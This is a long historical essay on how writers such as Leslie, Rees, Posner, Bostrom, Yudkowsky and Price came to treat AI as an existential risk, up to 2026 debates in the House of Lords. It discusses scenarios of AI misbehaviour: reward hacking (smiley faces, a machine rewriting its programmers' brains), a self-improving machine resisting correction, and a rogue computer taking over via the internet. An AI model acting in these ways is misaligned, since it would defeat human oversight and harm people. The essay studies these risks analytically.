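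Parson doubted that calculations like these could settle such questions. He thought cost-benefit analysis suited asteroids and climate change, where people mainly want safety at a reasonable price. But with accelerators, a society has to decide whether to give up some knowledge for the sake of caution, and with bioterrorism, how much liberty to give up for security. People disagree about these choices for moral and even spiritual reasons, and he expected them to produce figures to justify what they had already decided.

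A proposal to stop AI research would raise the same question about knowledge as RHIC did, and would be harder to enforce. Parson notes that the public can control colliders because they are so large and expensive. Biological research is cheap, widespread and closely tied to useful applications, so the knowledge is almost impossible to control. In 2004 AI research was more like biology in this respect, since a small group could do it with ordinary computers.

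Parson accepted Posner's conclusion that all four risks deserved more thought and effort, but called the common framework "a sketch so rough as to be nearly useless". He found that Posner had fallen back on arguments specific to each risk. This makes the omission of AI harder to defend on grounds of method, because the framework could have supported the same vague advice about robots that Posner gave about bioterrorism, which was to do more, without specifying what.

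### Near-gods and early hominids

Posner was sceptical about some of the benefits that count against caution. Parson describes Posner's "modest version of the precautionary principle", which holds that people in rich countries gain little happiness from becoming richer still, so further growth is unlikely to make up for a greater risk of catastrophe. This argument would reduce the $100 billion in the example above, but not other kinds of benefit, such as longer lives.

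The economist David Friedman had described a possible benefit of rapid scientific progress, in which humans become more or less immortal "near-gods". Posner called this "rather a dubious plus", and certainly smaller than the harm of extinction. He thought the change might itself be a form of extinction, since a near-god would be so unlike the person it came from. He argued that people regard the early hominids as extinct, even though one could say that they turned into us.

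Transhumanists hope for a change of this kind. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books explained that Kurzweil sees no conflict between humans and machines because we will all soon become machines ourselves, or more precisely software that could live in any hardware we liked. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also allows for such a future, since it concerns the survival and potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, which need not remain human. By Posner's standard, however, humanity could end if the transhumanist programme succeeded completely.

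Posner's comparison with early hominids is weaker than it looks, because some of them were our ancestors and their line gradually changed rather than dying out. If we still call them extinct, a species can become extinct without anybody dying early. Most people's horror at extinction has a good deal to do with the deaths, which account for half of Posner's $600 trillion; his allowance for future generations makes up the other half. If living people turned into near-gods and nobody died, he would calculate a loss only if he didn't count near-gods among those generations.

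He could reply that the people would have died. If a near-god is not the same person as the human it came from, conversion kills the human and puts someone else in their place. Few people would say that a patient had died because a treatment added fifty years to their life or improved their memory. The reply seems more plausible when a mind is moved into a computer, since the original brain might still be there afterwards, and its owner would not feel that they had gone anywhere.

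Proof that machines were conscious would have removed much of Leslie's objection to our being replaced by them. It would not have satisfied Posner, who would still doubt whether any of us had survived, even if his near-gods were conscious, happy and practically immortal.

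## Bostrom's 2002 paper and the 2008 volume that joined the two literatures

Posner suspected that people who turned themselves into near-gods would have gone extinct in the process. Two years earlier, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* had taken almost the opposite view, counting it as a catastrophe if humanity never makes such a change. Bostrom was a committed transhumanist who knew the movement's ideas about AI, so his paper is a useful comparison for the three surveys.

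According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), Bostrom joined the Extropians, an online transhumanist community, in the 1990s and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the same community and often corresponded with him. Bostrom gave an early version of *Existential Risks* as a talk in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. In a notice on the institute's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he suggested that the paper might become one of the institute's reports. When the paper came out in March 2002, he was teaching philosophy at Yale. The journal that published it was originally called the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

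### What counts as an existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom classified risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). A terminal risk either kills its victims or permanently cripples their chance of living the kind of life they want. Combining scope and intensity gives six types, which he illustrated as follows.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risks |
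| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of your car | Death |

By Bostrom's definition, a disaster that leaves survivors is existential only if it drastically and permanently reduces their potential. He counted a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be terminal for the cities it destroyed, but not an existential disaster.

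Rees's even odds of a severe setback to civilisation therefore cover many events that Bostrom left out. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, but he set no time limit, so his figure can't be compared directly with Leslie's either.

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired partly by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". He used "posthuman" to describe a society of beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours. AI could play a part in all four classes.

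| Class | What happens | How AI could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | A superintelligent machine pursues a mistaken goal and kills everyone |
| Crunch | Humans survive but never become posthuman | Possibly, a machine of limited ability holds humanity back indefinitely |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arises but achieves only a sliver of what was possible and desirable | A machine with faulty goals takes over, or its owners use it to impose their own values |
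| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value | Minds that spend nothing on play or pleasure outcompete those that do |

The crunches show how far the definition depends on transhumanist hopes. If people lived happily for a million years without ever improving on human biology, Posner would not call it a catastrophe. Bostrom would, and he named it "technological arrest". A reader can reject that judgement and still worry about the bangs, since almost anyone would regret the death of everybody on Earth, whether or not they hoped for a posthuman future. The transhumanist values affect how large the category is, but the case for fearing a lethal machine does not depend on them.

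### The solar system as a calculator

Bostrom described extinction by AI in a single paragraph. In his scenario, the makers of the first superintelligent machine accidentally give it the wrong goals. They might, for example, turn a subgoal, which is only a means to another goal, into a "supergoal" pursued for its own sake. He gives the example of a machine told to solve a mathematical problem. It converts the whole solar system into a giant computer to find the answer, killing the person who asked.

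That person presumably wanted the answer for some purpose and would rather have stayed alive than received it, but nobody gave the machine that preference. More computing power improves its chance of finding a solution, and it can build computers out of almost any matter, including people. It kills its user without disobeying an instruction, hating anyone or wanting power for its own sake.

Nothing like the calculator example appears in Leslie's 1996 article, in Rees's prologue or in what reviewers reported of Posner's robots. Leslie's machines replace us because people accept a bad argument about value, while Posner's compete with us or conquer us. The example would have fitted well in Rees's book, which dealt with misuse and error. It also shows how capable people could make such an error by stating a goal that sounds right and leaving out everything they take for granted.

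Bostrom assumed, without arguing for it, that the machine's "enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power" to destroy humanity, and he did not explain why its makers would fail to notice the problem and switch it off. He came closer to an answer when he discussed uploads, human minds copied into computers. An upload that learned to improve its own intelligence might become better at improving itself, and so quickly leave everyone else behind. This is Good's intelligence explosion, although Bostrom did not cite Good. For superintelligence he cited Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil, the economist Robin Hanson and his own earlier work.

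For further analysis of misdirected goals, Bostrom referred readers to "Friendly AI", which Yudkowsky had put online in 2001. Beard and Torres think Bostrom's warning echoes Yudkowsky, and this citation shows that they are right. The paper is therefore good evidence that transhumanists were discussing the control problem by 2001, but it is no evidence that a philosopher had found the problem independently of them.

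In a note, Bostrom also dismissed the most familiar version of the danger, calling it extremely improbable that humans would die out in a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability. He suspected that people overrate dangers that make good stories, such as an invasion of robot warriors that human heroes fight off, and underrate sudden extinction, which would make a dull film. Posner's robots were superintelligent, so the note doesn't strictly apply to them, but Bostrom's suspicion about good stories fits Posner fairly well because he had borrowed from *The Matrix*.

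### A danger to hurry towards

Bostrom ranked eleven bangs in rough order of probability and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. Engineered disease, which Rees bet on, came fifth, and asteroids and runaway warming came last. Bostrom offered the order as a starting point for discussion, but it puts AI higher than any of the three surveys clearly did.

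Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently ban a technology with large commercial uses, so he recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Although he considered superintelligence dangerous, he put it among the technologies to speed up. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that a superintelligence that arrived early could help with everything else, for instance by designing defences against nanotechnology. In 1965, Good had urged haste for a similar reason.

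The argument works only if the danger from superintelligence stays the same however long people wait. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of destroying humanity whenever it arrives, and removes all other risks if it doesn't. Suppose also that those other risks amount to 0.5% a year. Building it at once gives humanity an 80% chance of survival. In line with Bostrom's reasoning, waiting twenty years lowers that chance, to 72%. But if researchers use the twenty years to learn how to set a machine's goals, and cut the danger to 8%, waiting raises the chance of survival to 83%. The calculator story itself suggests that such research would be worthwhile.

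### What Bostrom took from Leslie

Bostrom cited *The End of the World* on the world's stock of plutonium, the history of mass extinctions, the ethics of human extinction and the doomsday argument, which he thought did not apply to our actual situation. He also recommended the first two chapters of Leslie's "excellent book" for more detail on some of the bangs.

Leslie's survey of risks by cause clearly influenced Bostrom's list of bangs. Leslie had ended his lists of natural and man-made risks with "something unknown", and Bostrom included "something unforeseen" in each of his four classes. Bostrom also named several dangers but set them aside, among them supernovae, supervolcanoes, a gradual loss of fertility, religious doomsdays and Schopenhauer's view that it would be better not to exist. All of these have counterparts in Leslie's classification. Bostrom seems to have gone through it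 and rejected what he found too unlikely.

None of the specific points Bostrom takes from Leslie concerns AI. Leslie's first two chapters discuss computers, so Bostrom's general recommendation may include that discussion, but his entry on superintelligence doesn't cite Leslie. The closest resemblance is in the appendix on whimpers, where Bostrom warns that the activities that pay best in a future economy "may not even be associated with any consciousness". This recalls Leslie's fear of successors that feel nothing.

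Leslie reached this fear by imagining that people would hand over the world because they wrongly believed the machines would be happy. Bostrom thought competition could produce the same result without that belief. Machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so those that put all their resources into productive work would soon outnumber the "hobbyists" that spent some on enjoyment. Societies could tax the workers to protect the hobbyists, but any society that refused to do so would outgrow the rest. Bostrom thought that preventing this might take a single authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. He cited his own working paper for a fuller treatment.

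Bostrom was also in personal contact with Leslie, whom he thanked for comments on *Existential Risks*. He thanked Bill Joy for discussions, but mentioned neither Rees nor Posner. Joy's essay probably influenced Rees, so Rees and Bostrom may have shared a source without being in touch.

Bostrom's influence on Leslie, Rees and Posner is harder to trace. Leslie's book came out six years before the 2002 paper. Rees and Posner could have cited the paper in their books, but it is unclear whether either did. Posner's chapter in the 2008 volume cites Rees's *Our Final Hour* but nothing by Bostrom, who was one of the volume's editors.

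### Rees and Posner in the 2008 volume

That chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), which brought together transhumanists and writers on catastrophe. The book has twenty-two chapters by specialists on subjects from supervolcanoes to insurance. Milan Cirkovic, an astronomer in Belgrade, had commented on Bostrom's 2002 paper, and the two conceived the book while he was visiting Oxford in 2004. Leslie did not write a chapter, but the editors thanked him for "stimulating our interest in extreme risk many years ago".

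The editors included any risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with existential risks as the most severe kind. A disaster that killed 10 million people would qualify, but one that killed 10,000 would not. An expert on influenza or nuclear terrorism could therefore contribute without holding any opinion about a posthuman future.

AI received thirty-eight pages in the 2008 volume, more than any other danger except nuclear terrorism, and far more than Rees or Posner seem to have given it in their own books. The editors warned readers not to treat page counts as a measure of seriousness. They wrote that AI was not an imminent risk, nor "as uncontroversially a serious cause for concern" as pandemics, but that in the long run it was arguably the main challenge to humanity's future.

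Rees wrote the foreword, which has three sentences on AI. He asked "what about Artificial Intelligence?", wrote that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention humans need ever make, and advised readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas on the fringe of science fiction. His 2003 headline had dropped the word "need" from Good's remark. In the foreword he restored it, and with it the remark's hopeful sense, but he still left out Good's proviso about control.

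The rest of the foreword follows the themes of *Our Final Century*. Rees discussed climate change, the loss of species, and individuals who could use biology or computers to do enormous harm. He expected the threat from such individuals to arrive within ten or twenty years, and counted superintelligence among the harder questions about the later decades of the century. He admitted he had once thought such speculation irrelevant to practical policy, but no longer did. He had become somewhat more willing to take AI seriously, but added nothing about how it might go wrong.

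In the 2008 volume, Posner did not mention AI, though his 2004 book had included superintelligent robots. He could choose his own examples, and he chose tsunamis, the flooding of New Orleans, asteroids, bioterrorism, the Brookhaven collider and, at greatest length, global warming.

Some of Posner's reasoning would have suited them. He imagined a climate disaster that might cost $1 trillion in 2024. In 2014 people will find out whether it is coming, and can still prevent it for $500 billion. Spending $100 billion straight away will not prevent the disaster, but it will stimulate inventions that halve the later bill. If there is a 70% chance that people will have to act, the early spending saves them nearly $130 billion on average, after interest, which is more than the $100 billion they spend. He compared the early spending to buying an option.

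Research into controlling intelligent machines could be an option of the same kind. It might cost little at first, make a later response much cheaper, and waste only a modest sum if the danger never materialised. Posner also argued that waiting is more dangerous if the climate can change abruptly, because disaster may arrive before anyone can respond. This argument for acting early is better than the one he gave in 2004 for postponing a response to distant technologies. He did not apply it to AI, but a similar fear of abrupt change was central to Yudkowsky's chapter.

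### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Palo Alto, whose purpose, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, explain, was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, held that the greatest danger was people's mistaken belief that they already understood AI. The core of his argument runs as follows:

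1. A superintelligent machine would be a very powerful "optimization process", able to steer the world towards whatever outcome its goals specify.
2. Intelligence does not make those goals kind. Natural selection also produces ingenious designs, and it has no concern for anyone's welfare.
3. People therefore have to give the machine suitable goals, and they may choose the wrong goals or fail to build in the ones they chose.
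4. A mistake may stay hidden while the machine is weak, because it can't yet do the things that would reveal it.
5. A machine that can improve its own program may become far more intelligent in a short time, and may then resist correction and win.
6. People need to learn how to build a "Friendly" AI before they learn how to build a superintelligent one.

Yudkowsky called choosing the wrong goals "philosophical failure", and used communism as his example. Most of communism's first supporters were idealists who believed it would make workers happier and better off. If they had programmed a machine to establish communism, it would have carried on after the evidence showed they were wrong. They would have done better to give the machine the goal of making workers happier and better off, and let it find out how to do that.

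Yudkowsky illustrated "technical failure" with a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then to reward more intelligent machines for producing it. Yudkowsky objected that the recogniser might also respond to a tiny picture of a smiling face. A weak machine could earn its reward only by pleasing people, but a superintelligent one might earn more by covering the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

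He supported this with a story about a neural network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on a hundred photographs, half with tanks and half without, and it then classified a hundred new ones perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky conceded that the story may be apocryphal, but wrote that failures of this type are a real concern for people who build such systems.

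Hibbard replied that the comparison did not fit his design, in which people's expressions of agreement would teach the machine what happiness is. Their answers would probably correct a machine that mistook smiley faces for happiness, as long as people saw what it was doing and could answer freely. But a sufficiently able machine might influence the answers. Yudkowsky gave the example of a machine that is meant to satisfy its programmers and rewrites their brains to make them as satisfied as possible.

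The fourth and fifth steps fill the gaps that Bostrom had left in 2002. The makers do not notice the mistake because the machine behaves well during development, and they cannot repair it afterwards because the machine is cleverer than they are. The argument therefore depends heavily on how fast machines improve. If they improved gradually over decades, people would see many small failures first and could learn from them. Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump because human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, whereas an AI could rewrite the program it thinks with. That difference makes a jump possible, but it doesn't show how likely one is.

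In their introduction, Bostrom and Cirkovic distinguished how quickly machines might surpass human intelligence from when this might happen. Someone could believe that computers will take a very long time to match an average person but will surpass us soon afterwards. Posner set superintelligent machines aside in 2004 on the grounds that they were decades away, but this does not address the risk that the transition, even if distant, could come with little warning.

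Yudkowsky did not regard disaster as inevitable. Some people told him that a friendly AI was impossible because a machine able to rewrite itself would remove any constraint on its behaviour. He answered that a machine able to change its goals would not necessarily want to. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he did not want people to die, and he argued that a machine with good goals would have the same reason to keep them.

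### Who supplied what

Rees brought his standing as Britain's Astronomer Royal to the 2008 volume, and Posner, a federal judge, contributed a way of comparing costs. Yudkowsky, who Ough says had until then worked outside academia, wrote the analysis of AI and the chapter on the biases that distort people's judgement of large risks. He took his definition of existential catastrophe from Bostrom, who had referred readers to Yudkowsky on the danger of misdirected goals.

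This division of labour partly reflects the editors' commissions. They asked Posner for a chapter on public policy and may not have expected him to discuss machines. But Rees could choose from the whole range of dangers and wrote only three sentences about machines. If either man had an analysis of his own, this was an obvious place to publish it. The volume is also not evidence that they had learned about AI from Bostrom's circle, since both had mentioned superintelligent machines in print several years earlier.

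James Hughes, another contributor to the collection, warned about the outlook that Bostrom and Yudkowsky shared. He discussed the singularity as a form of "techno-millennialism", a technological version of the old religious expectation that the world will soon end or become perfect. He thought that few people who study such futures, hopeful or afraid, are immune to this bias.

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005, worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement in its early years. It turned towards AI in the early 2010s, when machine learning began to advance quickly. According to Ough, Bostrom was then writing a general book about catastrophic risks, but the chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, his bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014).

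## Rees and the Cambridge centre from 2012 to 2026

While Bostrom's institute in Oxford was turning towards AI, Rees helped to start a similar centre in Cambridge. It grew out of a taxi ride that the philosopher Huw Price shared with Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. Price (2013) writes in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn was spending much of his time trying to make AI less dangerous, and that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer.

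Price was about to become professor of philosophy at Cambridge, where he already knew Rees, then master of Trinity College. He thought he could bring Rees and Tallinn and their circles together, and took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity. In 2012 the three launched the project that became the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). They concentrated on dangers from human technology because they considered asteroids and volcanoes better studied and probably less serious. The centre has since become a teaching department as well. Feder (2026), in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, reports that about thirty students from fourteen countries completed its first master's course in July 2026.

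### Who brought AI to Cambridge

Tallinn made AI a pressing matter for the founders. Price had heard of Good's intelligence explosion before the taxi ride, but he had never met anyone who worried about it so much, least of all someone with a successful career in software. Rees had mentioned superintelligent machines in print since 2003, but Price noted that Rees focused most on biotechnology.

The centre's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, divided the credit in the same way in about 2017, when the Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of the centre's funders, interviewed the centre's staff. He named Rees as the adviser most worried about biological weapons. He attributed the fear that people might build AI systems they could not control to Price, Tallinn and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

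The source of Tallinn's concern is less clear. io9, a science and technology website, quoted a talk he gave at the Singularity Summit, apparently in 2011. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, organised that conference, so Tallinn was in contact with Yudkowsky's circle by then and quite possibly learned about the danger from them. However, the remark io9 quoted is about "individuals and small groups wielding powerful technologies", which sounds more like Joy or Rees than Yudkowsky.

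Price told the Templeton interviewer that he was not involved in the transhumanist movement. He made his own case for concern in the 2013 essay, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence is a product of biological accidents and limits. A brain has to fit through the birth canal, for example, and run on the energy in an ordinary diet.
2. That intelligence has barely changed for thousands of years, and it is the reason humans dominate other species.
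3. Technology will probably escape those limits, either by altering our minds or by building machines that do the same things faster and better.
4. Nobody has good grounds for confidence that humans would come through such a change in reasonable shape.

Price argued that a computer might be dangerous even if, as some people object, it could never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime. In his view, the danger depends on how well a machine can control its surroundings. An automated furniture factory would be dangerous if it seized the resources we live on. He also challenged sceptics to say where machine ability must stop. If a machine could match a fish or an early mammal, he asked, what did evolution do next that no machine could copy?

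This argument avoids the question of machine consciousness, which had been central for Leslie. It makes a good case that machines could surpass us, but gives little idea of when they will or how likely they are to harm us. Price admitted he had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi. A Cambridge zoologist he met was worried about designer bacteria and found the risk from AI far-fetched by comparison.

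By about 2017 Price had decided that AI worried him most. He guessed that AI and synthetic biology each carried a risk of between zero and 10%, presumably over the century, but he thought their possible outcomes differed. Synthetic biology, in his view, would probably bring large benefits, with a small chance of disaster. He thought that even a pandemic that killed millions would not end civilisation, and that a germ might have to attack something everyone depends on, such as every species of grass, to do that. He thought AI could lead to utopia or dystopia, with not much in between. He credited this idea to Good, who had tried to estimate the economic value of an ultraintelligent machine and remarked that "the sign is uncertain".

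### Rees on machines that go rogue

When io9 asked Rees in about 2012 which technology concerned him most, he said it would be premature to pick one. Ten years earlier he had been willing to bet on a biological disaster. He may have become less sure, or thought it tactless to rank the dangers while setting up a centre with a man who feared AI. He told io9 that the odds of a severe setback to civilisation were about the same as in 2003. The article also mentions an advanced AI that could do catastrophic damage, but it is unclear whether the example was Rees's or the reporter's.

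Rees (2015) wrote about a machine takeover in much more detail three years later, in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, an essay for the website Edge. He asked whether robots would remain docile or start "going rogue". He wrote that a "hyper-computer" with a mind of its own might get into the internet and the devices connected to it, and so manipulate the rest of the world, and that it might treat humans as an encumbrance. He also imagined misuse, in which such a computer gives whoever controls it dominance over international finance. He did not rank AI below engineered disease in this essay, and wrote that many people, himself included, thought both fields already needed guidelines for responsible innovation.

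Some of this may have come from Bostrom. Rees wrote in the essay that the machine might have goals "utterly orthogonal to human wishes". A year earlier, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had used the same word for his claim that a machine of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. He was also on the Cambridge project's first list of advisers. So Rees's statements on AI from 2012 onwards are poor evidence of what he would have thought without Bostrom's circle.

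Rees argued in the essay that experts disagreed about the rate of travel but not the direction. He said few doubted that machines would surpass more and more human abilities, though cautious people expected this to take centuries instead of decades. He was exaggerating the agreement, since in his own Templeton interview he described the robot maker Rodney Brooks as believing that machines would never reach human-level intelligence. The rate also matters a great deal when deciding what to do now. A takeover in twenty years would call for urgent work on control, while one in 300 years could be left mostly to people who will know far more about the machines.

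In the Templeton interview Rees explained how control might fail, which he had not done in the prologue of 2003 or the foreword of 2008. He said that a household robot told to cook dinner might find no meat and put the cat in the oven, because nobody had told it that a cat is different. The example is a domestic version of Bostrom's calculator. Rees mentioned Russell and Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, as people who had thought about how to give machines common sense and ethics. He also doubted that an off switch would be enough, since people might not know what was happening until it was too late.

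Recent progress in AI had also impressed Rees. Expert players had helped program the chess computer Deep Blue, but the newer machines that won at Go and poker had taught themselves, and their programmers could not explain some of their best moves. Rees thought a very intelligent machine with access to the internet of things might be equally unpredictable in the physical world.

Even so, he called a takeover "rather remote in the future" and said that the misuse of biology scared him most. The interviewer then asked him to rank biology, cyber-attacks, AI and the environment. Rees put biology and cyber-attacks first in the short term, and climate change and the loss of species first in the long term, but left out AI.

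### Germs and power cuts

Rees's concern shifted increasingly from computers to networks. Rees (2015), in *A Christmas message from Martin Rees*, pointed out that cities would be paralysed without electricity and that supermarket shelves would be empty within days if supply chains failed. Leslie had warned in 1996 that information systems might break down catastrophically, but he did not explain how a breakdown could become so serious. Rees supplied some of the missing steps: people depend on a few connected systems for food and power, they keep few reserves, and a failure in one place can spread to the rest.

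His book *On the Future* (2018) kept to this ranking. In a talk about it that autumn, published as Carnegie Council's *On the Future* (2018), he said he worried particularly about "bio and cyber", because whatever can be done will be done by someone somewhere. The extract on CSER's website from a Sunday Times interview with him about the book mentions tampering with AI, alongside cyber-attacks and new viruses, as something small groups might do. He had shared this fear of misuse with Joy in 2003.

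*Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond* (Rees, 2019), a lecture on the same themes, gave more space to AI's everyday faults. A court or hospital might rely on a program that has an untraceable bug or can't give reasons for its decisions. Rees wrote that AI could already manage traffic and electricity grids better than people. If so, it may make these networks less likely to fail, but people will also depend on one more system, and engineers who no longer run a grid themselves may struggle to take over when the AI goes wrong.

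By contrast, he called the spread of biotechnology "nightmarish" because, as Joy had also argued, people can misuse it without the large facilities an atomic bomb requires. During the Covid-19 pandemic, in Futures Podcast's *Ensuring Humanity's Survival w/ Lord Martin Rees*, he again named cyber and biological attacks as the ways a few people could cause massive disruption.

Rees has been more dismissive of an AI takeover in his most recent statements. He told Andrew Keen's podcast, Keen On America, that he was "very skeptical" of takeover scenarios. The day before, Keen had interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 and fears human extinction. Rees thought engineered germs and the collapse of networks were greater dangers, and that society could break down within two or three days of a network collapse.

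He gave Parliament the same view on 4 June 2026, in a House of Lords debate on AI regulation. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Rees of Ludlow debates involving the Department for Business and Trade* (2026) records his suggestion that Hinton's talk of extinction "may be an exaggeration". He was less concerned about superintelligence than about breakdowns or sabotage of electricity grids, satellite navigation and the internet, which could spread around the world. He advised people to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar", a phrase he had used in 2008 about the fringe of science fiction. That summer he told Feder that his worst nightmare was either an engineered pandemic or the breakdown of global networks, and added that such threats were growing as AI and biotechnology advanced.

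AI could contribute to both nightmares by helping someone design a germ or sabotage a grid. Daniel Holz, the physicist who founded a similar centre in Chicago, told Feder that worries about AI usually concern "AI plus something else", such as nuclear command or cyber-attacks. On this view, AI makes other dangers worse, so lists like Leslie's and Posner's, which give it a separate entry, may understate the risk it poses.

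Not everyone has described Rees's position this way. A podcast summary on CSER's website describes him as considering AI one of the foremost existential risks, but the words are the interviewer's. According to the Zencastr listing for another interview, he thinks biotechnology poses a greater risk than AI, which is much closer to what he has said himself.

Rees's main fears in 2026 were therefore close to those of his 2003 book, whose prologue mentioned engineered viruses and software errors. They also had a source outside AI. He told the Templeton interviewer how much he admired the Los Alamos physicists he had known, such as Hans Bethe and Joseph Rotblat, who spent much of their later lives trying to control the weapons they had helped to create. After 2012 he could better explain how AI might escape control, thanks to his colleagues and the new self-taught machines, but he did not come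 to think it more likely. He called a takeover remote in 2017 and was very sceptical of it in 2026, though AI had advanced enormously in between.

Rees may disagree with Hinton partly about which disasters to count. He usually talks about severe setbacks to civilisation in the next decade or two. A week without electricity could cause such a setback, but most people would survive, and by Bostrom's definition it would be existential only if humanity never recovered. Someone asking what could kill everyone by 2100 has more reason to rank AI near the top, even if they agree with Rees about power cuts.

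### Successors in space

Rees has never thought that humans should be the end point of evolution. In the 2015 Edge essay he predicted that machines would do nearly all the thinking in the billions of years ahead. Organic brains have limits on their size and speed that computers do not share. Machines also don't need air, so they could do their largest work in space.

Rees expected the change to begin away from the Earth. In *Curtains For Us All?*, a 2017 talk, he imagined pioneers on Mars who would use genetic engineering and implants to adapt to a hostile planet, and perhaps download themselves into machines. They would have a strong incentive to change and nobody to stop them. In his 2019 lecture he wrote that robots would dominate space before anywhere else, and that this "should worry us less".

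Distance understandably reassures Rees, since machines building telescopes among the asteroids would not compete with us for farmland. But this reassurance depends on people on Earth holding back in the meantime. Rees told the Templeton interviewer that they would try to regulate cyborg technology and biotechnology there, but he also said that global rules on biotechnology would be as hopeless to enforce as the drug laws. If rules on AI are no easier to enforce, the post-human era could begin on Earth, among people who have not agreed to it.

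The successors Rees imagines might also be very strange. A 2022 New Statesman interview quoted his statement in *On the Future* that we can have "zero confidence" that the dominant intelligences a few centuries from now will have any emotional resonance with us. He seems to find this acceptable. In August 2025 he appeared on The Trajectory, a podcast about what should come after humanity, in an episode called *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. According to the host's summary, Rees thinks the true tragedy would be wasting the chance of a more diverse future, not the loss of our species.

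This conflicts with his warnings less than it seems to. He fears a pandemic or a collapse partly because it could prevent any successors from existing, a point he made in 2003 with his comparison to the first sea creatures on land. A rogue computer that wrecked civilisation and then broke down would be a disaster for the same reason. A machine that took over by force and then filled the galaxy with thought is a harder case. Rees's long view gives him little reason to mourn that outcome, so his objection would have to rest on what the machine did to the people alive at the time.

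The episode's title makes consciousness the condition for stepping aside, much as Leslie might have done, but nobody knows how to check whether a machine is conscious. In 2015 Rees thought we would have no more reason to call a capable robot a zombie, a being that behaves normally but feels nothing, than to call other people zombies. Two years later he told the Templeton interviewer that nobody knew whether electronic intelligence would be conscious, and that it would be hard to find out. If we still don't know when the choice arises, people who follow the title's advice might step aside for machines that feel nothing, the outcome Leslie feared.

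### Price's low bar

Price returned to AI in 2023, after the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with the harm AI was already doing. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) answered with the safety rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can ignore it. He thanked Rees for comments on the piece.

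Price supported the rule with examples. Emergency doctors treat many people who turn out to be well for suspected heart attacks, because sending one real patient home could be fatal. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, managers overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. An AI disaster could kill eight billion people, so Price thought those who wanted to dismiss the danger had to meet a far higher standard of proof than those who raised it.

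He used commercial flying to suggest a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from AI that threatens the species. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, and he assumed three serious accidents a year, which is roughly one for every ten million flights. Even an estimated risk of one in 1,000 would be 10,000 times that limit.

The comparison leaves it unclear what counts as a flight. If companies released 1,000 powerful systems, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of destroying humanity, the combined risk would be about one in 10,000. The limit is also so low that hardly anyone could show that a new technology meets it. Physicists assessing the Brookhaven collider had a well-tested theory, but their upper limits on the risk still differed enormously. Price's rule therefore needs a way to exclude idle fears, which was Park's complaint about Rees in 2003. Price proposed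 listening to experts, and pointed out that Russell and other leading AI scientists were among those giving the warning.

*Nature*'s editors had a different objection. They thought talk of all-powerful machines encouraged investment in AI companies and weakened the case for regulating them. If they were right, discussing a remote danger does some harm even when the danger is real. Price replied that regulators need to deal with present and future harms together, since today's decisions may limit what people can do later. This is reasonable, but he conceded that time and money are limited.

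People who agree that a danger is serious can still disagree about what to do. In a Lords debate in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Lord Strasburger argued that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation and called for a moratorium on superintelligent AI. Lord Tarassenko replied that nobody could enforce a moratorium, and wanted the government to consult on regulating general-purpose AI and on compulsory safety testing.

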